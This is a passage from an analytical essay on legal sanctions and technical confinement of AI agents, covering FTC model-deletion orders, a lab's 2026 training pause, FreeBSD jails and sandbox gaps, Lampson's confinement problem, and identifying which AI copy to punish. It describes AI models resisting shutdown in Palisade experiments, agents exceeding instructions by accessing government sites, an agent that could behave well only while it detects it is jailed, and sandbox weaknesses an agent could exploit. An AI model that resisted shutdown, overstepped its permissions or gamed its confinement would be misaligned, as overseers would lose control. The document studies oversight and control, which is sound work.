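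Doumar argued that the company could not fix prices while the marshal was preventing it from acting. That was true, but there was little left to prevent, because the price-fixing had stopped three years earlier and the business had a new owner. His deterrence argument was better, since a company that makes many times the maximum fine before anyone catches it will treat the fine as a cost of doing business. But a higher maximum fine would have solved that problem without closing any plants.

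In *United States of America v. James J. Harford* (1989), the Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions and the $1 million fine but reversed the imprisonment, probation and community service. The court called that part of the sentence "a nullity", and the government conceded the error. The Supreme Court had held in 1959 that a corporation may not be sent to jail, and the Sherman Act provided only a fine for companies.

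The appeal judges did not dispute that a marshal could physically close a bottling plant, but Doumar lacked the legal authority to impose that as a sentence. A judge who wanted to sentence an AI agent to a sandbox would also lack legal authority until a legislature created such a sentence, however easy the confinement was. Judges and regulators do already have some powers, though, to seize software or tell its owner what to do with it.

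### Seized bots and deleted models

On 12 January 2015, the public prosecutor in St Gallen seized the exhibits of Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that had bought Ecstasy online, including its program. The exhibition had closed the day before. Sophos (2015) reported that the stated purpose was to protect third parties from the drugs by destroying them. The danger came from the ten tablets, not the program, which was seized mainly because it was part of the same exhibit.

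The authorities returned the program after three months, having destroyed only the tablets. The artists announced that they and the bot "have been cleared of all charges" (Gorton, 2015, *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*). Including the bot was a joke at the law's expense, since it could not be charged with anything. CoinDesk reported that the authorities had withdrawn a prosecution against the artists themselves. The seizure achieved very little as incapacitation beyond destroying the drugs, because the show was already over and the artists could have run another copy of their code.

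Regulators in the United States have ordered companies to delete AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued such an order against Everalbum, a company that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed, even partly, from data it had collected illegally. The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the company had 90 days to do this. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so. The FTC later reached similar settlements with WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

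The deletion order in the Everalbum case took away what the company had gained by building models from data it should not have had, much as a court might take a thief's profits. The order did not depend on anything the models had done, and it would have applied even if they were perfectly safe.

The Rite Aid case is closer to incapacitation. The chain's facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC required Rite Aid to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The ban protected shoppers more than deletion alone could have, since Rite Aid might otherwise have bought another system.

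All these orders bind the models' owners, and the models themselves have no duties under them. The respondent in the Everalbum order is a Delaware company, which reported that it had complied. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete their copies, but its instruction does not bind them as a court order would. If a company ignores one of these orders, the regulator can seek penalties against the company.

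The FTC may now be losing interest in the remedy. In 2026 it settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group over allegedly deceptive handling of data, without requiring them to delete anything or pay. On the same day, according to Law360, Commissioner Mark Meador said that all options remained open but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". Deleting a model does so if the model is dangerous or its owner would otherwise profit from a wrong, but is less useful if the owner can easily train another.

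### When a developer stops its own models

OpenAI has suspended much more capable systems without being ordered to. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had also disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

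This was incapacitation but not a legal sanction, because no authority had found a breach and OpenAI decided for itself when the danger had passed. A company in that position knows its systems better than any court and can act within hours. But it also loses money every day it waits, which is a good reason to let someone else decide about the restart.

Since the pause, OpenAI has trained its most capable models without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

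The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. Under procedures that OpenAI announced in August, described by Fortune (2026), automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must pause the run if they can't. If those limits still apply, a model could keep running for about an hour after the monitors detect a problem. That may be acceptable for a model in a sealed training environment, but a trading agent can place a great many orders in an hour, so for such an agent the automatic stop matters more than the speed of the manual one.

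### Suspending an AI system that has rights

If a regulator wants to switch off the trading agent today, only people and companies, such as the bank, can claim a right to be heard. Alexander and Simon ask what would happen if a future AI system had rights of its own. They do not think current language models qualify for rights, and they do not recommend building systems that would.

Like Hoel and Aguirre, Alexander and Simon distinguish natural persons from companies. An AI-run company poses no problem here, because the state can dissolve it. They suggest that an AI system might count as a natural person if it could reason and govern itself, had a lasting identity, and could be relied on to act morally and keep its promises. It might also have to be conscious. They expect that such a system would have a right to continue existing, similar to the human right to life.

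The argument for suspending a dangerous AI system instead of deleting it is that deletion would end its existence. A suspended system could later carry on from where it stopped, as long as somebody preserved its weights and state. A computer pauses between steps anyway, so suspension is only a longer pause than usual. The system would lose its liberty, but governments routinely restrict human liberty for quarantine or detention before trial. Courts that balance one right against another normally look for the least restrictive measure that works. Since a suspended system cannot hurt anybody, deletion would rarely be necessary. The exception would be a system whose stored copy somebody might steal and restart, so the argument depends on secure storage.

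A long suspension would be a serious loss for an AI system. If it restarted after ten years, it would find its contracts expired and its projects abandoned, and some of the people it knew might be dead. Alexander and Simon understate this loss when they compare suspension to dreamless sleep, and even consider it less harmful than sleep because a sleeping person still ages. The system would lose less than if it were deleted, but the loss would be serious enough to require good reasons and regular review.

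American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and how strong the government's interest is. Under this test, a court could allow the government to suspend a system briefly and hold the hearing afterwards, because the authorities can correct a mistake by restarting the system and the government has a very strong interest in preventing a catastrophe. The hearing would have to come before a deletion, because a mistaken deletion is permanent.

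### Review, duration and release

Alexander and Simon describe a possible system in which a specialised AI without rights of its own would watch for published signs of danger and suspend any AI person that showed them. AI persons would also promise to report themselves if they noticed dangerous goals developing. A board of humans and AI persons would decide whether to restart a suspended AI person, which could appeal.

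Because a suspended system cannot speak for itself at the hearing, each AI person would name a human or artificial agent in advance to represent it. The board would appoint an agent for any system that had not named one. If it was safe, the system might instead take part from inside a closed virtual environment.

Alexander and Simon set no maximum length for a suspension, but they recognise that one that never ends is equivalent to deletion. They propose regular reviews at which the government would have to justify continuing the suspension. It might have to show that no recent advance in AI safety could fix the system without destroying its autonomy. They also see precedents for requiring the government to spend a certain amount each year on research into repairs, which is important because a suspended program does not improve by itself.

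Release would usually depend on retraining, which they compare to compulsory psychiatric treatment and would subject to the strictest scrutiny by courts. Retraining could change a system so much that it was no longer the system that had been suspended. A government could then effectively end a system's existence while formally respecting its right to continued existence.

If the AI person had already done serious harm, a trial with a higher burden of proof would follow the suspension. A conviction could lead to permanent alteration or deletion. Alexander and Simon would hold deletion to the same standards as the death penalty, which would rule it out in countries that have abolished capital punishment.

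Somebody would have to pay for years of storage. Alexander and Simon argue that this is affordable, citing Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The precedent is only partial, because many instances can run from one set of weights. Preserving each AI person's state as well could take far more storage, along with software and hardware that could still run it decades later.

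### Would rights get in the way of the off-switch?

Some well-known figures in the AI debate oppose AI rights because they want humans to remain able to switch AI systems off. Alexander and Simon name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work. They worry that once an AI system has a right to exist, people will find it harder to justify shutting it down when it begins to look dangerous.

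The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has defended AI rights at length, but he shares some of this worry. He writes in *Debatable AI Persons* that even partial legal protections would "hobble" safety measures such as shut-off, testing, confinement and involuntary modification.

Alexander and Simon reply in part that no human right to liberty is absolute either. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, to which they both belong, points out that people go to jail all the time and asks why AI systems should be different. If the law allows an AI system to be suspended before a hearing, a right to due process delays its restart, not its shutdown. This answers the objection about switching systems off, but it is a weaker answer for testing and involuntary modification, since Alexander and Simon themselves want courts to scrutinise forced retraining very closely.

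They also argue that rights could make a shutdown easier. Switching off a powerful system that has no rights takes less paperwork, but the system may resist. They cite the off-switch game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a system's willingness to let people switch it off depends on what it expects to lose. Suppose a system values carrying on at 100 and has a 30% chance of resisting successfully, with deletion if it fails. If giving in also means deletion, resisting is worth 30 and giving in is worth nothing. If the system believes there is a 60% chance that the authorities will eventually restart it, and doesn't mind the wait, giving in is worth 60.

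By the same calculation, the system would resist if it estimated its chance of release at below 30%. A promise of review would therefore have to be credible, and a government that kept suspended systems in storage indefinitely would give other systems a reason not to cooperate. The argument also assumes that the system calculates this way and trusts the courts.

Alexander and Simon would give rights only to systems with a robust inclination to act morally. The most dangerous systems would not qualify, so it would be legal to switch them off, but they would also have no promise of release to make them cooperate. The hardest case is a system that qualifies and later becomes dangerous, or that only pretended to be moral. Their proposal to suspend a system first and hold the hearing later covers that case if the monitor notices the danger in time and the off-switch still works.

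## How FreeBSD jails and other sandboxes confine a program

Confinement works only if the confined program can't change the rules. On most computers, the rules are enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through it to open a file, contact another machine or start a second program. FreeBSD, a free operating system in the Unix family, has had a sandbox built into its kernel since 2000. Its developers called it a jail, and its manual page, *JAIL(8)*, gives "prison" as another name. They built it to help companies that host websites.

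### The user who could do anything

Unix traditionally lets ordinary users change only what they have permission to change, while the administrator, known as root, can do anything. Kamp and Watson explain in *Jails*, a 2000 conference paper, that the kernel recognises root only by checking whether the user's number is zero. If it is, the kernel allows the request, "no matter how patently stupid it may be".

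This was a problem for a company that kept many customers' websites on one machine. Customers wanted to install their own software and run their own web servers, which required root's powers. But a customer with those powers could read or delete every other customer's files.

Some operating systems tried to limit root's power by splitting it into many small permissions. Kamp and Watson thought this made systems too complicated to manage, and that permissions which looked separate were often connected. For example, a backup program needs permission to read every file, including those that contain people's login keys, so it has almost as much power as root. Giving an AI agent permissions one at a time raises the same problem, because an agent allowed to read a mailbox to summarise it can also read any passwords in it.

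Jails instead leave most of root's powers alone and limit where root can use them. A hosting company can then give even an untrusted customer root's powers over one jail "without compromising the security of the entire machine", as Kamp put it in *Confining the omnipotent root*.

### From chroot to the jail

Unix already had a call, or request to the kernel, that restricted which files a program could open. The programmer Bill Joy added this call, named chroot, in March 1982, probably because he wanted to build a new version of the system using only the files in one directory. After a chroot call, one directory serves as the program's whole disk. The program can't open files outside that directory because it can't name them.

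Chroot restricts only a program's access to files. A program inside could still see and interfere with other customers' programs and use any of the machine's network addresses. Chroot was never meant to be a security measure, and people found several ways to get back to the rest of the disk.

The jail call fills these gaps. In the version that Kamp and Watson describe, it works like this:

1. The administrator of the host, meaning the main system outside any jail, fills a directory with everything the jail will need. This is usually a small copy of FreeBSD.
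2. A program with root's powers makes the jail call and gives the kernel the directory, a host name and a network address.
3. The kernel stores these details in a record, attaches the record to the program, and restricts the program to the directory with a strengthened form of chroot.
4. Whenever that program starts another program, the kernel attaches the same record to the new one.

The kernel checks the record when a jailed program makes a request. If the program tries to stop or inspect another program, the kernel blocks it unless both are in the same jail. A list of running programs shows only those in the jail. If the program tries to use every network address on the machine, it gets only the jail's addresses.

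Inheritance is especially important for AI agents. A coding agent often starts other programs, such as compilers, tests and scripts it has just written. If the restrictions applied only to the agent, it could get around them by writing and running a script. In a jail, the script runs under the same restrictions as the agent.

A jailed root user can still delete any ordinary file in the jail, change who owns it and stop any program running there. But they can't modify the running kernel, mount or unmount disks, change the network configuration, or create the special files that give programs access to hardware. Kamp and Watson went through about 260 places where the kernel gave root special treatment, and kept that treatment for jailed root users in only about 35.

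The kernel denies a jailed root user any power that nobody has deliberately granted, so a programmer who later adds a new power for root doesn't have to remember that jails exist. A court or regulator could confine an AI agent the same way, by listing what the agent may do. A list of forbidden actions would probably miss something, since nobody can foresee everything a capable agent might try.

FreeBSD has since relaxed some of the original limits. A jail can now have several network addresses, and the host's administrator can change many of its settings while the jail is running. By default a jail can't create other jails, but an administrator can allow it to. The new jails can never have more powers than the jail that created them. This suits an agent that starts helper agents, because it can confine its helpers but can't use them to escape its own restrictions.

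### Separate networks, resource limits and Capsicum

The original jail shared the host's network software. A newer option named VNET gives a jail its own network stack, with separate network interfaces, addresses, routing tables and firewall rules. *Jails and Containers*, a chapter of the official FreeBSD handbook, compares this to running each jail on a separate virtual machine. However, a jail's root user can change a firewall inside the jail, so a firewall rule meant to restrict the jailed program has to be on the host.

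Kamp and Watson's jails also had no good way to stop one customer from using up the processor time that others needed. FreeBSD later added rctl, a tool that limits what a jail can consume. According to FreeBSD's *RCTL(8)*, a rule specifies the jail, the resource, the limit and what happens when the jail reaches it. For example, `jail:agent:maxproc:deny=100` stops a jail named "agent" from running more than 100 processes at once. Other rules can limit memory, processor use or how fast a jail writes to disk. Depending on the resource, the kernel can refuse the request, slow the program down, log a warning or send the program a signal to stop.

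Capsicum works on a smaller scale. In *Capsicum* (2010), Watson, Anderson and colleagues describe a program that first opens the files and connections it needs, then asks the kernel to put it into "capability mode". After that, it can use only what it already has open or what another program passes to it. It can't look up other files by name or leave the mode, and the same limits apply to any program it starts. Watson and colleagues needed only about ten lines of code to confine tcpdump, a program that records network traffic, and about 100 for Google's Chromium browser.

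A program has to enter Capsicum's capability mode itself, whereas an administrator can put a program in a jail. Voss points out in *The Sandbox Inside the Jail* that every standard FreeBSD system has included Capsicum since 2014, but few programs use it, because the programmer has to restructure the program first. Capsicum is therefore a poor way to confine an AI agent that somebody else wrote. It is more useful for the small tools that an agent runs on untrusted data, such as a program that unpacks a downloaded file.

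### Containers and virtual machines

Most companies run their servers on Linux, which has no jails but has containers that do a similar job. Voss explains that Linux developers built containers from namespaces, each of which separates one aspect of the system, such as files, processes or the network. Linux gained six kinds of namespace between 2002 and 2013, and tools such as Docker combine them. A virtual machine goes further by running a complete second operating system with its own kernel.

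| | What it shares with the host | What it has of its own |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD jail | Kernel and hardware | Usually files, user accounts and a network address; a network stack with VNET |
| Linux container | Kernel and hardware | Much the same, depending on which parts the administrator combines |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, and the software that divides it up | Kernel and complete operating system |
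| Separate computer | Nothing except any network that connects them | Everything |

Jails share the host's kernel, and flaws in that kernel have sometimes weakened them, so FreeBSD's handbook calls a jail a strong boundary but not an absolute one. Containers have the same weakness, and Voss argues that they have another, because most container escapes come from mistakes in combining the parts, whereas FreeBSD delivers a jail as a single piece. This is plausible, but Voss is a FreeBSD enthusiast and gives no figures.

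Administrators can also make mistakes with jails. The handbook lists more than a dozen permissions they can grant a jail, and warns that each one makes the jail's privileged users a little more like the host's root. Since version 15.0, FreeBSD has also offered "service jails", which share the host's entire file system and can change files anywhere on it. A court order for a firm to keep an agent "in a jail" would therefore mean little unless it specified which files, connections and resources the agent could use.

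### A coding agent in a jail

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix faults in one of its programs. Two published set-ups show how it might confine the agent. The technical blog tspi.at describes running OpenAI's coding agent Codex in a jail, and wal.sh's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents with FreeBSD Jails* does the same for Anthropic's Claude Code. A stricter version could combine three restrictions:

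- **Files:** the agent can read and run the host's compilers and other tools but can't change them. It can write only to one folder, which contains a copy of the faulty program, and to a space for temporary files.
- **Network:** the jail has its own address, and a firewall on the host lets that address contact only the service that runs the AI model.
- **Memory:** the rule `jail:agent:memoryuse:deny=8g` limits the jail to 8 gigabytes.

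The agent can then read the code, edit it, run tests and start other programs. It could also delete everything in its folder, but the company would still have the original. wal.sh recommends saving a snapshot of the jail before each risky task, so the operator can undo all the agent's changes with one command.

The agent can't alter the host's files or see what other programs are running there. It can't download a missing code library or publish its work either, so an employee has to fetch the repaired program from the folder. If the employee then runs that program outside the jail without checking it, the jail gives no protection against any harmful code the agent added.

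Making a file read-only protects it from changes but does not keep it secret. In the set-up described on tspi.at, the agent can read any file on the host that its user account can read. It can also send what it reads to the model service, because it has to send the model text to get an answer. Passwords and customer records should therefore not be visible in the jail.

Limiting the network to one destination is also easy to get wrong. The tspi.at setup lets the agent use the host's whole network connection. According to wal.sh, its agents can reach only code-hosting sites and servers that supply software packages. But the firewall rules it publishes restrict the type of connection and not the destination, so an agent could contact any ordinary website. Its checklist for new jails tests whether an agent can reach GitHub, a code-hosting site, but not whether the firewall blocks other sites.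 Anyone inspecting a sandbox for a court would have to test what the agent can reach, because even an honest operator's description may be wrong.

A jail can exceed its memory limit even under a "deny" rule. In *limiting jail memory use with rctl/racct* (2025), a message to a FreeBSD mailing list, Andriy Gapon reported that the web browser Firefox, under the same 8-gigabyte rule, always used slightly more than its limit, by up to about 3%. Johnston (2025), in *Re: limiting jail memory use with rctl/racct*, explained that the kernel checks memory use only about once a second. If a jail is over its limit, the kernel takes some memory away from its programs, but without regard to what they are using, so they may take the same memory back almost at once. In Gapon's test, this cycle kept one processor core busy nearly all the time.

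A 3% overrun hardly matters for a coding agent. More worryingly, the manual warns that a memory limit of this kind, though meant to protect the host, may "kill the machine due to thrashing". Thrashing means that the computer spends its time moving data between memory and disk instead of doing useful work. An administrator who needed a firm limit could use a virtual machine with a fixed amount of memory.

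In both set-ups, the operator supervises the agent less because it runs in a jail. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. wal.sh turns off these requests inside the jail, arguing that the jail provides the protection instead. That is reasonable for changes to files in the jail, which the operator can undo, but less so for anything the agent does over the network. wal.sh's agents can publish code online, and restoring a snapshot won't retrieve code that somebody has already downloaded.

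Neither set-up would be enough to confine an agent that was trying to escape. tspi.at assumes an agent that is "buggy or overly enthusiastic rather than actively malicious", and recommends a separate computer for software that may be hostile. wal.sh relies mainly on a second computer even for ordinary agents. The operator's passwords stay on a machine that the agents' machine can't log in to, and the two computers together cost less than $400. At that price, a court could reasonably ask why a firm had not used this kind of confinement.

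### Where the model runs

In both set-ups, the jail confines the agent program but not the AI model, which runs outside it. The agent program sends the model instructions, some code and a record of what has happened so far. The model sends back the next step, and the agent program carries it out. With Claude Code and most other commercial agents, the model runs on another company's servers.

An 8-gigabyte jail would be far too small for a large model. The one that tspi.at uses has 432 billion parameters, according to its name. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 216 gigabytes, 27 times the jail's limit.

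This limits what a court could achieve by confining an agent. If the administrator removes the jail, the agent stops, but the model keeps serving other customers. If the administrator blocks the connection to the model, the program in the jail may keep running but no longer receives decisions to carry out. The operator could also connect the same program to a different company's model, which would then make the decisions without any visible change to the jail.

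A jail can still hold much of what is important in an agent, because the agent's instructions, notes and passwords are usually in the program around the model. A simple agent like Byrd's is small enough for a bank to put all of it in one jail.

Some model services also run web searches or programs on their own servers when the model's output calls for them. The customer's jail does not control those servers, so an agent allowed to contact only the model service may still be able to reach many other destinations through it.

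### Why a useful program can't be completely isolated

Computer scientists recognised this difficulty long before there were AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a program somebody else wrote. A modern example is a tax program that needs to know its user's income. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

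He noted that such a program can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data. If it does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong results as evidence to claim restitution, but a leak usually leaves no sign. This is still true of AI agents. A firm will probably notice if a coding agent ruins its software, but the firm and its customers may never find out that the agent has sent the customers' records to the wrong place.

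The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, which bars it from calling any other program. Lampson dismissed this as "quite impractical", because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. He grouped the ways data might escape into three kinds: storage that somebody else can read, legitimate channels meant for communication, and covert channels that nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

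His example of a legitimate channel is the bill. The owner has to see the bill to be paid, so the program could hide information in the amount. If the bill could come to any of 1,024 amounts, it could convey one of 1,024 prearranged messages, or ten bits of information. The leak is small, but the customer can't do away with the bill.

Lampson thought confinement was possible in principle under demanding conditions. The program must not keep any data from one job to the next. Every other program it calls must be either trustworthy or confined too. The customer must also control what goes into each remaining channel. For instance, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the owner could refuse the job if the total was wrong. Where full control is impractical, the customer could settle for limiting how much information gets out.

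An AI agent breaks most of these conditions in ordinary use. It often keeps notes between jobs, and it calls a model service that the customer can't confine and has to trust. Its legitimate channel can also carry far more information than a bill, since a single page of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits. Kamp and Watson say that jails are not meant to block covert channels, but an agent that is allowed to send whole pages of text hardly needs a covert channel, because it can leak information in those pages.

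Confining the trading agent poses a more basic problem, because the agent does harm through its legitimate channel. If the bank jails the agent and lets it contact only the model service and the exchange, the agent can still spoof freely, because the kernel handles a deceptive order like any other message to a permitted address. Cutting the agent off from the exchange would stop the spoofing, but also all the lawful trading that the bank wants the agent for.

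Lampson's idea of controlling what goes into each channel suggests a compromise. The bank could put a separate program between the agent and the exchange, and have it block orders that fit a spoofing pattern or require every order to stay open for a minimum time. A minimum time would increase the risk that somebody accepts a spoofer's false orders, but it would also hurt honest traders who need to cancel quickly. Cloudflare's commercial sandbox for AI agents, as wal.sh describes it, has a similar checkpoint. Every outgoing request passes through a program that logs it and adds any password it needs, so the agent never holds the password.

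A checkpoint like this has to interpret what the agent is doing, which is much harder than checking an address. FreeBSD can check whether a message is going to the exchange, but detecting whether the order it contains is deceptive requires knowledge of markets. Preventing this kind of harm depends more on the quality of the checking program than on the strength of the jail.

### How a jail differs from a prison

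A jail and a prison both limit where the inmate can go and whom it can contact, but they have little else in common.

| | Prison | FreeBSD jail |
|---|---|---|
| Before or after a wrong | After a conviction, or while the suspect awaits trial | Usually before the program has done anything |
| Fixed term | Usually, set by a court | None; it normally lasts until an administrator removes it or the last program inside it ends |
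| Effect on the inmate's aims | May reform or embitter the prisoner | None, unless somebody also changes the model or its instructions |
| Effect on copies elsewhere | People have no copies | None; other copies keep running |
| Ability to keep working | Prisoners lose their jobs and most of their contacts | Most programs work normally |
| Who holds the key | The state | The host's administrator, who often works for the agent's operator |

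The first difference makes a jail awkward as a penalty. Careful operators put programs in jails as a precaution, so an agent that breaks the law may already be in one. A court could then only tighten the restrictions, for example by removing access to a network destination or requiring a person to approve each message that leaves the jail. Whether or not that counts as punishment, it would be useful only if it blocked the route the agent had used to do harm.

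A jail doesn't change an agent's aims, so good behaviour inside it is weak evidence that the agent is safe to release. Good conduct in prison is similarly weak evidence, because prisoners know that the parole board is watching. Any program on FreeBSD can also read a setting that shows whether it is in a jail, so an agent could choose to behave well only while it is confined.

Jails are even easier to copy than the table suggests. FreeBSD's handbook explains how to set up a jail as a template and clone it as often as needed, and wal.sh reports that creating a new jail takes about three seconds. An order that confined one jail would not affect the others, so someone would have to trace them all before the order could work.

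The most important difference is that a jailed program can't loosen its own restrictions, but the host's administrator can change many of them while the program is running or remove the jail altogether. When the jail is removed, FreeBSD by default signals the programs inside to stop and kills any still running after ten seconds. This gives the administrator an off-switch at least as quick as the one OpenAI has built for its own models.

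Unlike a prison governor, who gains nothing by letting a prisoner out, a bank may earn a great deal by reconnecting its confined trading agent to the exchange. The marshal who could have closed Allegheny Bottling's plants worked for the court, not the company. A court that wanted to keep an agent confined would need someone similarly independent, such as an outside company, to run the host. Otherwise it would have to rely on the operator to keep the agent in the jail, and penalise the operator for letting it out.

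## Whether a sanction can reach the right AI system

Even a perfectly secure sandbox confines only the programs inside it, so somebody has to decide which programs to put there. Courts seldom face this problem with people, because each person has one body. An operator can copy an AI agent, and the agent can start copies of itself, combine their work and end them, all within seconds.

The difficulty of reaching the right AI system causes more trouble for some of the four positions than for others. If only people and companies are legally responsible for what AI does, a court needs to know whose agent caused the harm, but not which copy. If an AI system can be an offender, the court has to convict the one that committed the offence. Deterrence works only if the penalty sets back the goals of the agent that chose the act. Confinement doesn't depend on the agent's goals, but it fails if the authorities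 miss one copy that can do the same harm.

### The home network

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A householder accepts an offer from Anthropic's Claude to speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network's performance, and others consult a service built on OpenAI's GPT-7. Small, cheap agents running on Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, examine the router and look for nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa, which controls the household's devices, coordinates with the rest. After twenty minutes, the householder gets an offer of a 60% improvement.

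Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, partly by entering unchanged default passwords. That is a federal crime. The householder asks Claude to investigate. Claude reports that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with its own AI agents. It also reports that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had then approved one of the proposed routes. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the system that gave the approval.

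Arbel, Goldstein and Salib ask how many AI agents are in their story. The original Claude and its seventeen copies could count as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory. The GPT-7 service came from another company, but it may have worked so closely with the Claudes that it should be counted with them.

Investigators might want to establish either thin identity or thick identity. Thin identity ties what an AI system did to a human being. Suppose a single criminal had tricked GPT-7 into hijacking home networks, GPT-7 had started fifteen Qwen agents to help, and the householder's Claude had innocently fallen into their trap. Thin identity would lead the FBI to the criminal. Banks establish something similar when they check who a new customer is. Thick identity picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units, each with a consistent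 set of goals. It would show whether the mysterious Claude was working with the householder's other Claudes, for MeshBoost or for somebody else.

Thin identity is hard to establish because even careful users would rather not be traceable in case an agent does something unexpected. Starting a new instance is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law needs thick identity as well, for the same reason that it needs to be able to sanction the Wal-Mart employee who commits murder and not only Wal-Mart.

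### What a court could aim at

A court that wanted to stop the trading agent's spoofing could choose among several targets, each with its own weakness.

| What the court sanctions | How the spoofing could resume | Who else would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | The bank starts another | Almost nobody |
| Every instance of the model | The bank switches to a different model | All the model's other users |
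| The weights | Somebody runs a surviving copy | All the model's other users, permanently |
| The trading account | The bank opens another | Clients whose money is in the account |
| The bank | Another company runs the same agent | Shareholders and staff |

Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* concludes from difficulties like the first two that punishing AI agents is impractical. But a court could target something between one instance and the whole model by ordering the bank to stop every instance connected to its trading account, whichever model they run on. That would end the spoofing without disturbing the model's other users, and the exchange's records would show whether the bank had complied. Nobody would have to decide how many agents the bank had been running. Such an order works because one company controls all the instances and has to obey the court. In the home-network story, nobody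 controlled all the agents, so no single order would have been enough.

### Penalties that land on the wrong agent

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why deterrence needs accuracy. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never change what Betty does. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. To deter the twins, the law must therefore punish the right one if they are selfish and both if they share a goal.

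The trading example can show how much accuracy is enough. In Nerantzi and Sartor's version, manipulation is worth 9.6 before any sanction and lawful trading is worth 2. The chance of detection is 20%, and a sanction of 100 always reaches the agent that manipulated the market. The calculation below drops that last assumption, and is an extension of their example rather than part of it. Let q be the chance that the sanction for a detected act reaches the agent responsible. Manipulation is then worth:

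9.6 − 0.2 × q × 100 = 9.6 − 20q

This equals 2 when q is 0.38. If the sanction reaches the right agent less than 38% of the time, manipulation pays better than lawful trading and the sanction does not deter it.

| Chance that the sanction reaches the right agent | Value of manipulation with a sanction of 100 | Break-even sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −10.4 | 38 |
| 75% | −5.4 | 51 |
| 50% | −0.4 | 76 |
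| 25% | 4.6 | 152 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 380 |

Deterrence can therefore work despite many mistakes. A regulator could also compensate for missing some offenders by raising the sanction, but a sanction that misses the offender may fall on an innocent agent. An agent that earns 2 from lawful trading would do better to leave the market once its chance of bearing another agent's sanction of 100 exceeds 2%. If the sanction were 380, that threshold would fall to about 0.5%.

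The calculation assumes that each agent is like the selfish Betty. If a hundred copies share one goal and a court correctly identifies and suspends the copy that broke the law, the group loses about 1% of its capacity and can probably replace it, so the suspension deters none of them.

Some evidence suggests that whether other copies exist affects how models behave. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib cite experiments in which Palisade Research tested whether AI models would interfere with their own shutdown. Models that already interfered did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Perhaps these models treat a surviving copy as a continuation of themselves. But this wording was also more dramatic, and it might have increased interference because it resembled stories about machines that fight to survive.

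### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. They expect AI agents to sort themselves into A-corps, so officials wouldn't have to work out which instances share goals. AI systems would run an A-corp, and people would own it and have to disclose their ownership. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though a court could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud.

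Each A-corp would have a secret digital key. The owner would give it to an AI manager, which could act for the company and issue narrower permissions to other AI systems. In the home-network story, the manager might let one instance of Claude inspect the network settings but not change them, and let another spend up to $100. Everything the A-corp did would carry a digital certificate, which a bank or supplier could check against a public registry in a fraction of a second. Browsers already check the identity of websites in a similar way. After a crime, investigators could trace the permission behind the act to the manager's key, and from there to the owner.

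Anything done with the certificate would legally count as the A-corp's act. The A-corp couldn't blame a rogue instance, because the law would not recognise the instance as a separate party. A court would fine the A-corp in whose name the instances had acted, without having to decide whether eighteen Claudes are one agent or eighteen.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would eventually require AI agents to use an A-corp for any significant public action, and require businesses to check the agents' certificates. They would make this compulsory because a pedestrian can't choose which self-driving car hits her, and a money launderer may prefer to deal with agents that show no certificate. The owner's name could stay private unless investigators needed it, much as a shop can accept a bank card without learning everything the bank knows about the cardholder. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations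 that govern themselves through software, which is a step in this direction.

A certificate shows which key authorised an act, but not who was using the key. If the key is stolen, the sanction falls on its owner. Certificates also help only where someone requires them. A stock exchange can reject any order without a certificate, so an A-corp would make the trading agent easy to trace. A router that accepts a default password doesn't require a certificate, so the mysterious Claude would have left none there. If it belonged to an A-corp, that company's records might identify it, but investigators would first have to know which company to ask. A-corps are therefore better suited to trades and contracts than to the break-in used as an example to introduce them.

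### Whether scarce resources would create stable agents

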